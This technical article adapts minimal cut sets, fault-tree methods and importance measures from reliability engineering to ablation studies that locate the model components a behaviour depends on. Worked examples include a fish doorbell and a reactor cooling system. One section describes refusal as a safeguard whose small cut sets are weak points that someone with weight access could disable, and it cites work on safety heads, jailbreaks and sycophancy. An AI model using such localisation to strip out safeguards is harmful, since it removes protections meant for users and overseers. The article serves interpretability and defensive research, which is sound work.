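# Minimal cut sets for locating the components a dangerous model behaviour depends on

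## Cut sets, path sets and the removal of model components

In reliability engineering, a cut set is a group of parts whose joint failure stops a system from working. It is minimal if no smaller group within it would do the same. Engineers list minimal cut sets to see where a system is weak. A cut set with only one part is a single point of failure, while a system whose smallest cut set has four parts survives any three failures. Cut sets are part of fault tree analysis, which traces a system's failure back to combinations of failed parts. H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in 1962 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, and the nuclear and aerospace industries still rely on them.

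Researchers can also switch off parts of a language model, singly or together, and observe what changes. Like engineers, they can then ask which small groups of parts a behaviour depends on, in the sense that removing the whole group ends it. The behaviour might be unwanted, such as lying, or one that developers added deliberately, such as refusing harmful requests.

### A small example

Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, explain the method with the "fish doorbell", a real device in Utrecht. An underwater camera films migrating fish in front of a lock. The lock opens if it has electricity and either the public or the lock's operator raises the alert. Members of the public watch the stream online and ring a virtual bell, and the operator can watch the same feed. The three components are E (electricity), P (public) and O (operator).

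A structure function turns a list of the components that are present into a yes-or-no verdict on the system: 1 if it works, 0 if it does not. Here

φ = x_E × max(x_P, x_O),

where each x is 1 if the component is present and 0 if it is missing. Electricity and the alert feed an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and the public and the operator feed an OR gate, which needs only one. (A fault tree tracks failures instead of working parts, so there the two gates swap places.)

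Marichal (2014), in *Structure functions and minimal path sets*, gives the definitions in this form. A path set is a set of components that keeps the system working when everything else is gone. A cut set is a set of components whose removal stops the system even with everything else in place. Either kind is minimal if no proper subset of it is a set of the same kind. The whole example then fits on two lines:

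- Minimal path sets: {E, P} and {E, O}
- Minimal cut sets: {E} and {P, O}

Losing the electricity and the operator together also stops the lock, but that cut set is not minimal, because losing the electricity is enough.

The minimal path sets determine the minimal cut sets, and vice versa, through hitting sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection. For the path sets {E, P} and {E, O}, E alone hits both. A hitting set without E needs P to hit {E, P} and O to hit {E, O}. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {E} and {P, O}, which are the minimal cut sets. In the other direction, a hitting set for these cut sets must contain E and either P or O, so the minimal ones are the original path sets, {E, P} and {E, O}.

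A cut set must contain at least one component from every path set, because the system still runs if any path set is left intact. A path set must likewise contain at least one component from every cut set, because if the surviving components include none of a cut set, all its members have been removed and the system fails.

This argument requires the system to be monotone (or coherent, in engineering), meaning that removing more components never restores a lost function. Without monotonicity, an intact path set would not guarantee that the system works, because another component still in place might stop it. Caltais and colleagues point out that fault trees with only AND and OR gates are always monotone. The duality for monotone systems is also textbook material well outside engineering. *Trust a Few* (2026), which covers trust assumptions in protocols, discusses it alongside Raymond Reiter's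 theory of diagnosis, where the minimal diagnoses of a faulty system are the minimal hitting sets of its conflicts.

### The parts of a transformer and how to remove them

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. Each part of the model takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The parts are arranged in layers (GPT-3 has 96), each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block consists of attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another. The MLP block works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron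 computes a single number, its activation, which sets how much of a fixed vector the neuron adds to the stream. Researchers also work with directions, which are patterns across many of these numbers and need not line up with any one neuron. A component is any of these that researchers can remove or alter on its own.

Ablation is the removal itself: a researcher overwrites a component's output and runs the model again. Since the parts add their outputs to the stream, this is easy to write down. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) puts a mask variable, 0 or 1, in front of each head. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same device and writes the output of a layer's attention block as

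a = ξ₁h₁W₁ + ξ₂h₂W₂ + … + ξₙhₙWₙ,

where hᵢ is what head i computes, Wᵢ is the matrix that carries it into the residual stream, and ξᵢ is the mask. Setting ξᵢ to 0 deletes that head's term and leaves the learned parameters as they were. The row of ξ values has the same form as the input to a structure function, a 0 or a 1 for each component.

Ablation can replace a component's output with zero or with another value. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over some reference set of prompts and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation keeps the average and removes only the deviation. Another common method swaps in the component's activation on a different prompt, so the rest of the model receives a realistic value that doesn't match the current prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which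 loosely likens ablation to knocking out a gene, distinguishes full ablation from a version that deletes a head's contribution to later heads' outputs but leaves their attention patterns unchanged.

### From failed parts to failed tests

When we apply these engineering terms to a model, a component fails when it is ablated, and the system fails when the behaviour test fails. A behaviour test is a yes-or-no rule, with its prompts and threshold, that decides whether the behaviour is still present. To evaluate the structure function on a set of components, we ablate everything outside the set, run the test, and record 1 if the behaviour is still present or 0 if it is not. A cut set is then a set of components whose joint ablation ends the behaviour.

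Path sets resemble the circuits that interpretability researchers look for, which are parts of a model's computation that account for a behaviour. A faithful circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is ablated, so it is nearly a path set. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) states that an ideal circuit should be necessary, sufficient and minimal, but notes that when circuits are redundant, a part of the model may affect the behaviour only after the primary circuit is removed. The fish doorbell has this property. While the public is watching, nobody notices that the operator has gone home, so a test that removes one component at a time would score the operator as irrelevant.

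Two parts of the method carry over less well to models. An engineer can usually derive the structure function from the plans of the plant, whereas in a model each value of the function takes a set of runs to measure. The function may also not be monotone. *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads in reasoning models that work against refusal, and ablating 3% of such heads could bring the success rate of attacks below 10%. If some heads hold a behaviour back, a refusal that disappears after one ablation might well reappear after another. A cut set could then stop being a cut set when components are added to it, and the exchange between cut sets and path sets would fail. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves the exchange for neural networks only if the test is monotone.

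### What has to be settled first

A model's cut sets are defined only relative to a chosen unit, replacement value, set of prompts and threshold, so researchers who choose differently can get different cut sets from the same model.

The choice of which unit to remove matters because the candidates differ so much in size and number. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 24,576 MLP neurons and 384 attention heads in GPT-2 medium. When its search drew from a single pool of both, it picked MLP neurons almost exclusively, so the paper treated each layer's neurons as one block. Single neurons may also be too fine a unit to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored the importance of components on two separate halves of a dataset and compared the rankings, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.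 Agreement was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100. The same paper gives a good reason to remove components jointly, since adding up the neurons' separate effects did not predict the effect of removing them together. In all 50 groups of 100 neurons it tested, the separate effects summed to a negative number, yet ablating the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of cases.

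The choice of replacement value can greatly change the measured effect of removing a component. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found that zeroing 12 chosen neurons in a small Qwen model cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while giving the same neurons their values from other questions changed almost nothing.

A cut set found on one kind of prompt may not be a cut set on another. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of heads whose removal makes a model's answers look, to a classifier, like those of a speaker with a condition such as aphasia. Of 18 such sets, found using two tasks labelled Cinderella and sandwich, only one reached its target on both tasks. The sets from the two tasks overlapped, in most cases by more than chance, but removing only the shared heads never reached the target on either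 task. A likely reason that cut sets don't carry over between tasks, given by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) in *HeadVis*, is that what a head does across all data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

An average over prompts can hide poor results on individual prompts. *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examines a circuit by measuring how much of the full model's preference for the right answer the circuit recovers. The average looked reasonable, but few individual prompts came near 100%, and some exceeded 10,000%. The circuit would therefore pass a test that requires success on average but fail one that requires success on nearly every prompt, and the same problem applies to any cut set scored in the same way.

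The last choice is the threshold below which a behaviour counts as removed. Some tasks have a natural threshold. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) tests whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, using pairs of sentences with a singular and a plural subject. It counts a pair as correct only if the model gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in both sentences. For other tasks, researchers have to choose a threshold, and the result depends on their choice. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the 14 most influential heads in each of six models of the GPT-2 family and tried all 16,384 subsets. For each subset, they swapped in activations from a second prompt and recorded how often the model's answer changed to match that prompt. They wanted the smallest set that carries the answer, which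 is closer to a path set than to a cut set. Five of the models differed only in the random seed of their training. At one threshold each of those five needed two heads, but at a threshold of 0.95 some needed two and others three. In one model the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy did not change.

### A handle or a weak point

If an unwanted behaviour has a small cut set, whoever runs the model can stop the behaviour by ablating a few components. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) comes close to this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Removing carefully selected attention heads reduced compliance and mostly preserved benign behaviour, while only partly turning down the same heads had weak and inconsistent effects. Preserving benign behaviour is important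 because the definition of a cut set does not require it, and ablating every component would also stop a model from lying.

Redundancy makes cut sets harder to find. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear, and describes three heads that can substitute for one another, which were found by ablating heads in pairs. There may also be no small cut set among the chosen kind of component. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines sign errors in mathematics. The best single head had under 7% of the effect of the MLP layers taken together, and ablating it corrected no errors. In a Qwen model, zeroing every head in layer 77 also corrected none of the 44 errors in a first sample or the 147 in a second. This suggests that heads were the wrong components to search, although it doesn't rule out a cut set of heads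 spread over several layers.

When the behaviour is a safeguard, such as refusal, a minimal cut set is a weak point. In network security, *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) describes a minimal cut set as a smallest combination of components and suppliers whose compromise is enough for an attack to succeed. If refusal depends on a few attention heads, anyone who can edit the model's weights or activations needs to disable only those heads, and developers would want to know that before they release the weights. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) builds up a group of such heads one at a time, and *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* looks for a minimal set of learned features that refusal depends on.

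The two uses require different amounts of work. One cut set is enough to disable a behaviour, provided the set is small and removing it does little other damage. A defender needs a nearly complete list of cut sets, because an attacker can use any of them, and protecting only the one that a search found leaves the others open. Finding a cut set of five heads proves that removing those five is enough, but it does not rule out a cut set of two.

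Neither use requires a complete account of how the model computes. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking such accounts, toward work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This shift makes partial localisation more relevant.

### Whether anyone has done this under that name

No study appears to have applied minimal cut sets, by that name, to a behaviour of a language model. Nine searches of arXiv, the web and the news in early December 2026 found none, but they could have missed a recent paper or a passing use in an appendix, because such searches match by meaning rather than by exact phrase and web indexes run some months behind. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names minimal cut sets as a classical parallel to its own construction, but it is not about the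 components of a model. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* includes the concept under the name "blocking-sets".

The nearest thing to a full list of cut sets in a language model comes from a second experiment by Yavuz, on questions that take two steps to answer. For example, a riddle about *The Lion King* requires the model to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them, overwriting the activations in each subset with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). The answer to the riddle counted as flipped if the model no longer scored "Scar" above "Simba". He recorded every subset that flipped the answer while none of its proper subsets did. These are minimal cut sets, with a swapped activation as the replacement and a single prompt as the test. On the Lion King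 riddle, the smallest such set had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Across all the questions, the smallest sets ranged from one neuron to eight. Overwriting 12 random neurons never flipped an answer.

In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group of 12 flipped the answer, Yavuz also found two minimal sets with no neuron in common. He correctly takes this to mean that the group is not one indispensable unit. Disjoint cut sets are separate ways to fail, so a system with many small ones is fragile rather than redundant. The lock in Utrecht, for example, has two disjoint cut sets, {E} and {P, O}, and needs at least one working component from each to open. Yavuz's figures fit this reading. Disjoint sets turned up in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only weakly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it preferred it strongly, although he picked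 the dividing line after seeing some of the results. The neurons' effects were also roughly additive, so many different small sets of neurons can overturn a weak preference.

A set that is minimal among the 12 is also minimal in the whole model, because minimality depends only on the set's own subsets. However, the list omits any cut set that includes a neuron outside the 12, and some of those could be smaller. Testing every subset also does not scale much beyond 12 components. GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards, has 144 attention heads and so about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets of heads. Reactor engineers faced the same problem decades ago with pumps and valves, and they found ways to list cut sets without testing every combination.

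## A reactor cooling system: exact and approximate ways to list cut sets

Reactor engineers can avoid testing every combination because they have the plans of the plant. They draw a fault tree from the plans, and a computer can then derive the cut sets from the tree by substitution. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, applies this method to a reactor's water supply with one valve and two pumps, where one working pump is enough. The example is more instructive if both pumps also share a power supply.

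The system then has four components: the valve V, the pumps P1 and P2, and the power supply B. A pump and its power together make up a pump train. Three statements describe how cooling can fail:

- Cooling fails if V fails or if both trains fail.
- Train 1 fails if P1 fails or B fails.
- Train 2 fails if P2 fails or B fails.

Since a fault tree tracks failures, "both trains fail" is an AND gate and the other gates are OR gates.

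### Expanding the tree by hand

MOCUS, which Fussell and Vesely proposed in 1972, is the best-known method for finding a tree's cut sets. In *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, Jahanian (2025) describes it using a table that starts with the failure at the top of the tree as its only entry. At each step, the algorithm replaces a gate with its inputs. It puts the inputs of an OR gate in separate rows, because any one of them is enough, and keeps the inputs of an AND gate in one row, because all of them have to fail.

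| Step | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| Start | cooling fails |
| Expand the top gate | V; both trains fail |
| Expand "both trains fail" | V; train 1 and train 2 |
| Expand train 1 | V; P1 and train 2; B and train 2 |
| Expand train 2 | V; P1 and P2; P1 and B; B and P2; B and B |

Every row at the end is a cut set, though not always a minimal one. The algorithm first removes repeats within a row, so "B and B" becomes B. It then applies absorption, which deletes any row that contains all of another row. {P1, B} and {B, P2} both contain {B}, so they are deleted. The minimal cut sets are {V}, {B} and {P1, P2}.

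{B} is a single point of failure in a part of the system that looks redundant. A drawing of the pipes would show two pumps that back each other up, and neither pump's failure alone stops the water.

B is a simple case of common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components at once. The expansion found it only because B was in the tree. An engineer who forgot the power supply would get {V} and {P1, P2}, and the calculation would not reveal the mistake. Vesely and colleagues therefore suggest labelling every component with properties such as its manufacturer, location and energy source, and looking for cut sets whose members all share a label. In one of their examples, a minimal cut set consists of a relay and three timers. If the timers are identical, a single cause might disable all three, so that cause and a relay failure would be enough to disable all four components.

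Something similar could happen in a language model. Two attention heads might be able to replace each other while both depend on the same earlier component for their input. A search limited to the two heads would find a two-component cut set, but a search that included the earlier component would find a cut set with just one.

### Binary decision diagrams

MOCUS lists every minimal cut set if it runs to the end, but the table can become enormous. An AND gate over ten OR gates, each with ten inputs, produces ten billion rows before absorption. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 component failures and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets.

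A binary decision diagram represents the same information without listing every row. Randal Bryant developed the modern form in the 1980s for Boolean functions in general. In *BDDs Strike Back* (2022), Basgöze, Volk and colleagues trace its use for fault trees to two papers from 1993.

The diagram works like a flowchart. Each node stands for one component and has two branches, one for the case where the component has failed and one for the case where it works. Components come in the same order along every route, and each route ends in either "system fails" or "system works". If two parts of the diagram are identical, the software keeps only one copy. With the order V, B, P1, P2, the cooling system needs four nodes:

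1. V: if it has failed, cooling fails. Otherwise go to B.
2. B: if it has failed, cooling fails. Otherwise go to P1.
3. P1: if it works, cooling works. Otherwise go to P2.
4. P2: if it has failed, cooling fails. Otherwise cooling works.

For a larger tree, the software builds the diagram from the bottom up. It starts with a one-node diagram for each component and combines these at each gate.

The finished diagram gives the exact probability of system failure, without a list of cut sets. Working upwards from the last node, the software computes at each one

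p × (failure probability along the "failed" branch) + (1 − p) × (failure probability along the "works" branch),

where p is the component's own probability of failure. Suppose that failures are independent, and that V fails with probability 0.001, B with 0.002 and each pump with 0.03. The value at P2 is 0.03, and at P1 it is 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009. At B it is 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.0009 = 0.002898, which is the probability of losing both trains. At V it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.002898 = 0.003895, the exact probability of losing cooling. If each pump had its own equally reliable power supply, the probability of losing both trains would be only 0.00102, so sharing the supply nearly triples it.

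To get cut sets from the diagram, the software follows each route that ends in failure and collects the failed components along it. With the order above, this gives {V}, {B} and {P1, P2} directly. If the order is P1, V, B, P2 instead, the diagram has six nodes, because V and B each appear twice, once for the case where P1 has failed and once for the case where it works. Two of its five routes to failure give the non-minimal cut sets {P1, V} and {P1, B}. The algorithm that Basgöze and colleagues use removes such sets by comparing the two branches at each node. V and B already cause failure when P1 works, so the algorithm deletes them from the branch where P1 has failed, which leaves {P1, P2}. This shortcut requires a monotone tree.

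Two extra nodes do no harm, but a bad order can make the diagram exponentially larger. Consider a plant with 20 pairs of pumps that shuts down if both pumps in any pair fail. If partners are next to each other in the order, the diagram has 40 nodes. If all the first pumps come before all the second pumps, it has 2,097,150, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of failed first pumps before it reaches the second pumps.

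Finding the best order is hard, so programs rely on rules of thumb. Basgöze and colleagues compared programs on 215 fault trees, and the largest diagrams the programs could handle had more than a million nodes. For the larger trees, one program's diagrams were sometimes less than a tenth the size of another's, mainly because it ordered the components slightly differently. Trees for sprinkler systems and railway stations took less than a second. However, Rauzy, Meléndez and Nieto report that for many real nuclear models, full conversion is computationally infeasible.

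### How nuclear engineers approximate

Most nuclear risk assessments therefore use an incomplete list of cut sets and an approximate total. This practice goes back to the earliest software. A program called PREP, released in 1970, had a mode that simulated the failure of each component, then every pair, then every group of three, and recorded which combinations made the system fail. It was too slow for large cut sets in large trees, and MOCUS replaced it two years later. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a major early assessment of US reactors, kept only cut sets of one or two components when it calculated the risk from independent failures, and examined larger ones only for common causes.

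According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. MOCUS was still the core method of many fault tree tools in 2003, according to Rauzy's *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm* (2003). *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, still teaches engineers to use cut sets as an approximate solution where they cannot calculate the exact one. Engineers can also use the same list to rank components by importance.

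The simplest way to estimate the probability of system failure is to add up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. This is the rare-event approximation. For the cooling system it gives

0.001 + 0.002 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0039,

compared with the exact 0.003895. The sum is slightly too high because it counts some cases more than once, such as V and B failing together. Inclusion-exclusion corrects this by subtracting the probability of each pair of cut sets occurring together, adding back the triples, and so on, but a long list of cut sets has far too many such combinations.

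Many programs use a different formula, the min-cut upper bound. If Q₁, Q₂ and so on are the probabilities of the cut sets, the bound is

1 − (1 − Q₁)(1 − Q₂)(1 − Q₃)…

Jahanian shows that it never exceeds the simple sum. For the cooling system it is exact, because no component belongs to more than one cut set. When cut sets overlap, it can still be too high.

Truncation, which discards cut sets below some probability to keep the list manageable, is riskier. For the cooling system, a cut-off of 0.001 keeps {V} and {B} but removes {P1, P2}, which contributes about 23% of the total probability. Anyone reading the shortened list would also conclude that the pumps don't matter.

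Real cut-offs are much lower, but the lists are also much longer. Epstein and Rauzy, in *Can We Trust PSA?*, give the example of keeping a thousand cut sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each while ignoring a million at around 10⁻¹¹ each. Each ignored set is about a hundred times less likely than a kept one, but together they account for most of the risk, so the estimate is too low by a factor of about ten. Truncation therefore makes a plant look safer than it is. Adding up the probabilities of overlapping cut sets has the opposite effect, so the two errors may partly cancel, but an engineer can't tell how much without the exact answer.

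Epstein and Rauzy obtained exact answers for one large nuclear model by converting all 181 of its accident sequences into decision diagrams. The usual method, which also approximates the effect of safety systems working as intended, gave wrong results for a significant proportion of the sequences. Epstein and Rauzy warn against drawing definitive conclusions from one model, but their results show that the approximations can fail in practice.

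The usual method is most reliable when component failures are rare. Boufenar and Merrouche (2025), in *Application of Binary Decision Diagram Approach for Fault Tree Quantification*, consider it sufficient in most cases but suggest that earthquake studies, in which many components are likely to fail, may need a more accurate method. Jung and Riley (2014), in *Strength of ZBDD Algorithm for the Post Processing of Huge Cutsets*, describe one compromise between the two approaches, a variant of decision diagrams that solves very large trees quickly. It still truncates, but with a very low cut-off.

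### Ablations are not rare failures

When failures are rare, larger cut sets are less probable. If each component fails one time in a thousand, a cut set of one component has a probability of 10⁻³, a cut set of two 10⁻⁶ and a cut set of three 10⁻⁹. An engineer can then ignore large cut sets, unless there are a great many of them or their members share a cause of failure.

An attention head has no comparable failure rate. It is absent when a researcher ablates it and present otherwise. We could still give every component a probability of 0.5, which makes all combinations of removed components equally likely. For the cooling system, the sum over cut sets is then

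0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25,

which is not a possible probability. The exact value is 0.8125, because 13 of the 16 combinations stop the cooling.

The min-cut upper bound is still exact for this system only because its cut sets don't overlap. Epstein and Rauzy consider a system of six components that fails when any three of them fail, which has 20 overlapping minimal cut sets. When each component fails with probability 0.1, the sum of the cut set probabilities is 0.02 and the exact probability of system failure is 0.01585. At 0.5, the sum is 2.5, the min-cut upper bound is 0.93, and the exact probability is 0.66.

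When all components have the same probability, a cut-off by probability is equivalent to a cut-off by size. If each has a probability of 0.5, for example, discarding cut sets below 0.1 discards every set with more than three members. A search over model components may as well limit the size directly, though for different reasons. Engineers leave out large cut sets because they expect them to contribute little to the risk. In a model, large cut sets may be numerous, and removing one may be just as effective as removing a small one. But large sets take longer to find, and removing many components is more likely to damage other abilities.

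The limit on group size has to be low because a researcher has to test each group separately. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about 17 million groups of four. A model with 1,024 heads has 178 million groups of three.

A search with a size limit can still establish a minimum size for cut sets. If a researcher has tested every set of up to three heads and none of them ends the behaviour, the smallest cut set of heads has at least four members for that test and that kind of ablation. *Causality and Temporal Dependencies in the Design of Fault Management Systems* (2017) describes an engineering version of this search, which generates cut sets in order of increasing size from a formal model of a system that includes possible faults. The search can stop at any time and still give lower and upper bounds on the full collection of minimal cut sets.

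### Searching without a diagram

Algorithms for listing cut sets are still improving. *Fast-MCS* (Janardhanan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for networks, where a cut set is a group of nodes whose failure disconnects two others. In a German communication network with 17 nodes, for example, Ulm and Hamburg lose contact if Frankfurt and Leipzig both fail. The method finds all the minimal path sets between two nodes, then converts them into minimal cut sets by repeatedly splitting the collection by whether each set contains the most common node. The same conversion could be done by hand for the fish doorbell.

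Janardhanan and colleagues ran the new method on every pair of nodes in 13 communication networks with 11 to 40 nodes. It was about 100 times faster than trying combinations of nodes on small networks, and over 1,000 times faster on larger ones. An older algebraic method was faster on small networks by less than a tenth of a second, but the new method did at least 80% better on the largest.

That speed depends on having a map of the network. MOCUS and decision diagrams likewise need a fault tree, and nobody has one for a language model's behaviour. A transformer's architecture is known exactly, but it is a poor substitute. Almost everything in it is connected, because every head can receive information from every head in earlier layers through the residual stream. The architecture doesn't show which connections a behaviour uses, or whether two inputs are both necessary or can replace each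 other. Both depend on the learned weights, and deriving provably correct cut sets from those weights is hard for all but small networks.

Engineers make mistakes in their fault trees too. One exercise in the *Fault Tree Handbook* concerns a pressure tank that ruptures if its pump runs too long. Students often go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch and miss a relay that accounts for 86% of the estimated risk, but they can find it by going back to the wiring diagram. Weglian recommends reading through the cut sets to check for missing single points of failure or for two identical pumps that the tree treats differently.

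A researcher studying a model has to infer the gates from ablations. This is closer to what PREP did in 1970, since trying combinations requires knowing only whether each one causes failure. Suppose V, B, P1 and P2 were attention heads with unknown connections. Ablating them one at a time would show that V and B are each a cut set, and that the behaviour survives the loss of P1 or P2 alone. Ablating P1 and P2 together would end the behaviour, so {P1, P2} is also a cut set. These five ablations are enough to find all the minimal cut sets, because every other combination contains at least one of these three.

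If the behaviour is monotone, this list determines the structure function (the behaviour needs V, B and at least one of P1 and P2) but not how the components are wired. The cut sets would be the same whether B powered the pumps or was a second valve in line with V. To tell these two systems apart, the researcher would need a different experiment, such as ablating B and measuring whether the outputs of P1 and P2 change.

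## A three-component toy behaviour: Birnbaum and Fussell-Vesely importance

Many studies score each component and then look closely only at the highest scorers, instead of testing combinations of heads. Engineers also rank components, using importance measures. These measures are easy to calculate by hand for a small example, and the results show why a common way of scoring heads misses redundant ones.

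Take a behaviour that needs component A and at least one of B and C. It has the same structure as the fish doorbell, so its minimal cut sets are {A} and {B, C}. Now remove each component independently with probability q. The behaviour ends if A is missing, or if A is present but B and C are both missing. The probability of losing it is therefore

q + (1 − q)q² = q + q² − q³,

which is 0.109 for q = 0.1 and 0.625 for q = 0.5.

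### Two ways to score a component

A component's Birnbaum importance is how much the probability of losing the behaviour rises when the component goes from certainly present to certainly removed. The behaviour is certain to be lost if A is removed, but if A is present, it is lost only when B and C are both removed, which has probability q². A's Birnbaum importance is therefore 1 − q².

Without B, the behaviour needs both A and C, and at least one of them is missing with probability 1 − (1 − q)² = 2q − q². With B present, the behaviour ends only if A is missing, which has probability q. The difference is q − q² = q(1 − q), which is also the probability that A is present and C is missing, the only case in which B matters. C has the same score because B and C are interchangeable.

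Lambert (1975), in *Fault Trees for Decision Making in Systems Analysis*, credits the measure to Z. W. Birnbaum, who introduced it in 1969. Lambert points out that it doesn't depend on the component's own probability of failure, so a reliable valve and an unreliable one in the same position get the same score.

Fussell-Vesely importance, named after the researchers who proposed MOCUS, is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the component is completely missing, divided by the probability of losing the behaviour. The only minimal cut set containing A is {A}, which is missing with probability q. The only one containing B or C is {B, C}, which is completely missing with probability q². Dividing by the probability of losing the behaviour, q + q² − q³, gives an importance of 1/(1 + q − q²) for A and q/(1 + q − q²) for each of B and C. Xiao and Chen (2024), in *A Hybrid Real-Time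 Framework for Efficient Fussell-Vesely Importance Evaluation*, call Fussell-Vesely importance the most commonly used importance measure for fault trees.

| q | Birnbaum, A | Birnbaum, B or C | Fussell-Vesely, A | Fussell-Vesely, B or C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.917 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.917 | 0.826 |

At q = 0.5 the Fussell-Vesely values add up to 1.6, so they are not shares of a total. All eight combinations of present and missing components are equally likely at that q, and five of them end the behaviour. A is missing in four of the five, and B and C are both missing in two, so the combination with all three missing counts towards all three values.

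Engineers also use the name Fussell-Vesely importance for a slightly different quantity, which Lambert calls criticality. Weglian calculates it as the fraction by which the probability of failure would drop if the component never failed. For q = 0.1, criticality is 0.908 for A and 0.083 for B, close to the values in the table, but for q = 0.5 it is only 0.6 and 0.2. The two measures differ because both cut sets can be missing at once. If A, B and C are all missing, putting B back doesn't restore the behaviour, so this case counts towards B's Fussell-Vesely importance but not its criticality.

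### Why single ablations miss B and C

The simplest experiment on a model is to ablate one component and leave the rest intact. This measures Birnbaum importance at q = 0, because every other component is certain to be present. A scores 1 − 0² = 1. B and C each score 0 × (1 − 0) = 0, even though removing both of them ends the behaviour, as removing A does.

The same holds for any monotone behaviour with a yes-or-no test. At q = 0, a component scores 1 if it is a cut set on its own and 0 if it isn't. Single ablations therefore find every cut set with one member and no others, which is the main reason rankings based on them miss redundant components.

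A component D that the behaviour never uses would also score 0. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model, so no score that uses only these can tell them apart. Removing B first separates C from D, because ablating C then ends the behaviour, while ablating D still changes nothing. Gong and colleagues also measured how well different scores ranked backup heads in GPT-2 small above other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single ablation reached 0.603, and the growth in a head's effect after removal of the primary heads reached 0.941.

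The reverse experiment, which ablates everything and then restores one component, measures Birnbaum importance at q = 1. It gives a nonzero score only to components that can sustain the behaviour alone. No component in this example can, so even A scores 0.

### Averaging over q gives the Shapley value

Since the scores depend on q, we could average Birnbaum importance over all values of q from 0 to 1. A's score of 1 − q² averages 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, while B and C each score q − q², which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

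These are the components' Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley introduced the concept in the 1950s as a fair way to divide the gains from a joint effort among the players in a game. To get the values directly, remove the components one at a time in each possible order and note which removal ends the behaviour:

- In the orders ABC, ACB, BAC and CAB, it is A.
- In the order BCA, it is C.
- In the order CBA, it is B.

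A ends the behaviour in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each.

The two calculations agree because giving each component an independent removal time, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, makes all removal orders equally likely. If A is removed at time q, each other component has already been removed with probability q, so the chance that removing A ends the behaviour is A's Birnbaum importance at q. Averaging this chance over A's removal time is therefore the same as averaging A's Birnbaum importance over q.

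Engineers arrived at this quantity separately. Barlow and Proschan (1975), in *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, proposed measuring a component's importance by the probability that its failure is the one that brings the system down. Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, explain that this equals the Shapley value when component lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution. They credit Guillermo Owen with the shortcut of averaging over q, which uses a function from Owen (1972), *Multilinear Extensions of Games*. In this example, that function is the probability that the behaviour survives, with a separate probability for each component.

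Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed that setting q = 0.5 gives the Banzhaf value, a measure of voting power in game theory. According to *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012), reliability engineers call the same number Birnbaum's structural importance. It is the fraction of the other components' states in which changing a component changes the outcome. This is true for A in three of the four states of B and C, and for B in one of the four states of A and C, which again gives 0.75 and 0.25.

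### What q means for a model

Attention heads have no failure rate, so the analyst chooses q, which sets how much of the rest of the model to damage while measuring one component. Raising q shifts the measurement from a component's importance in a nearly intact model to its importance when little of the model is left.

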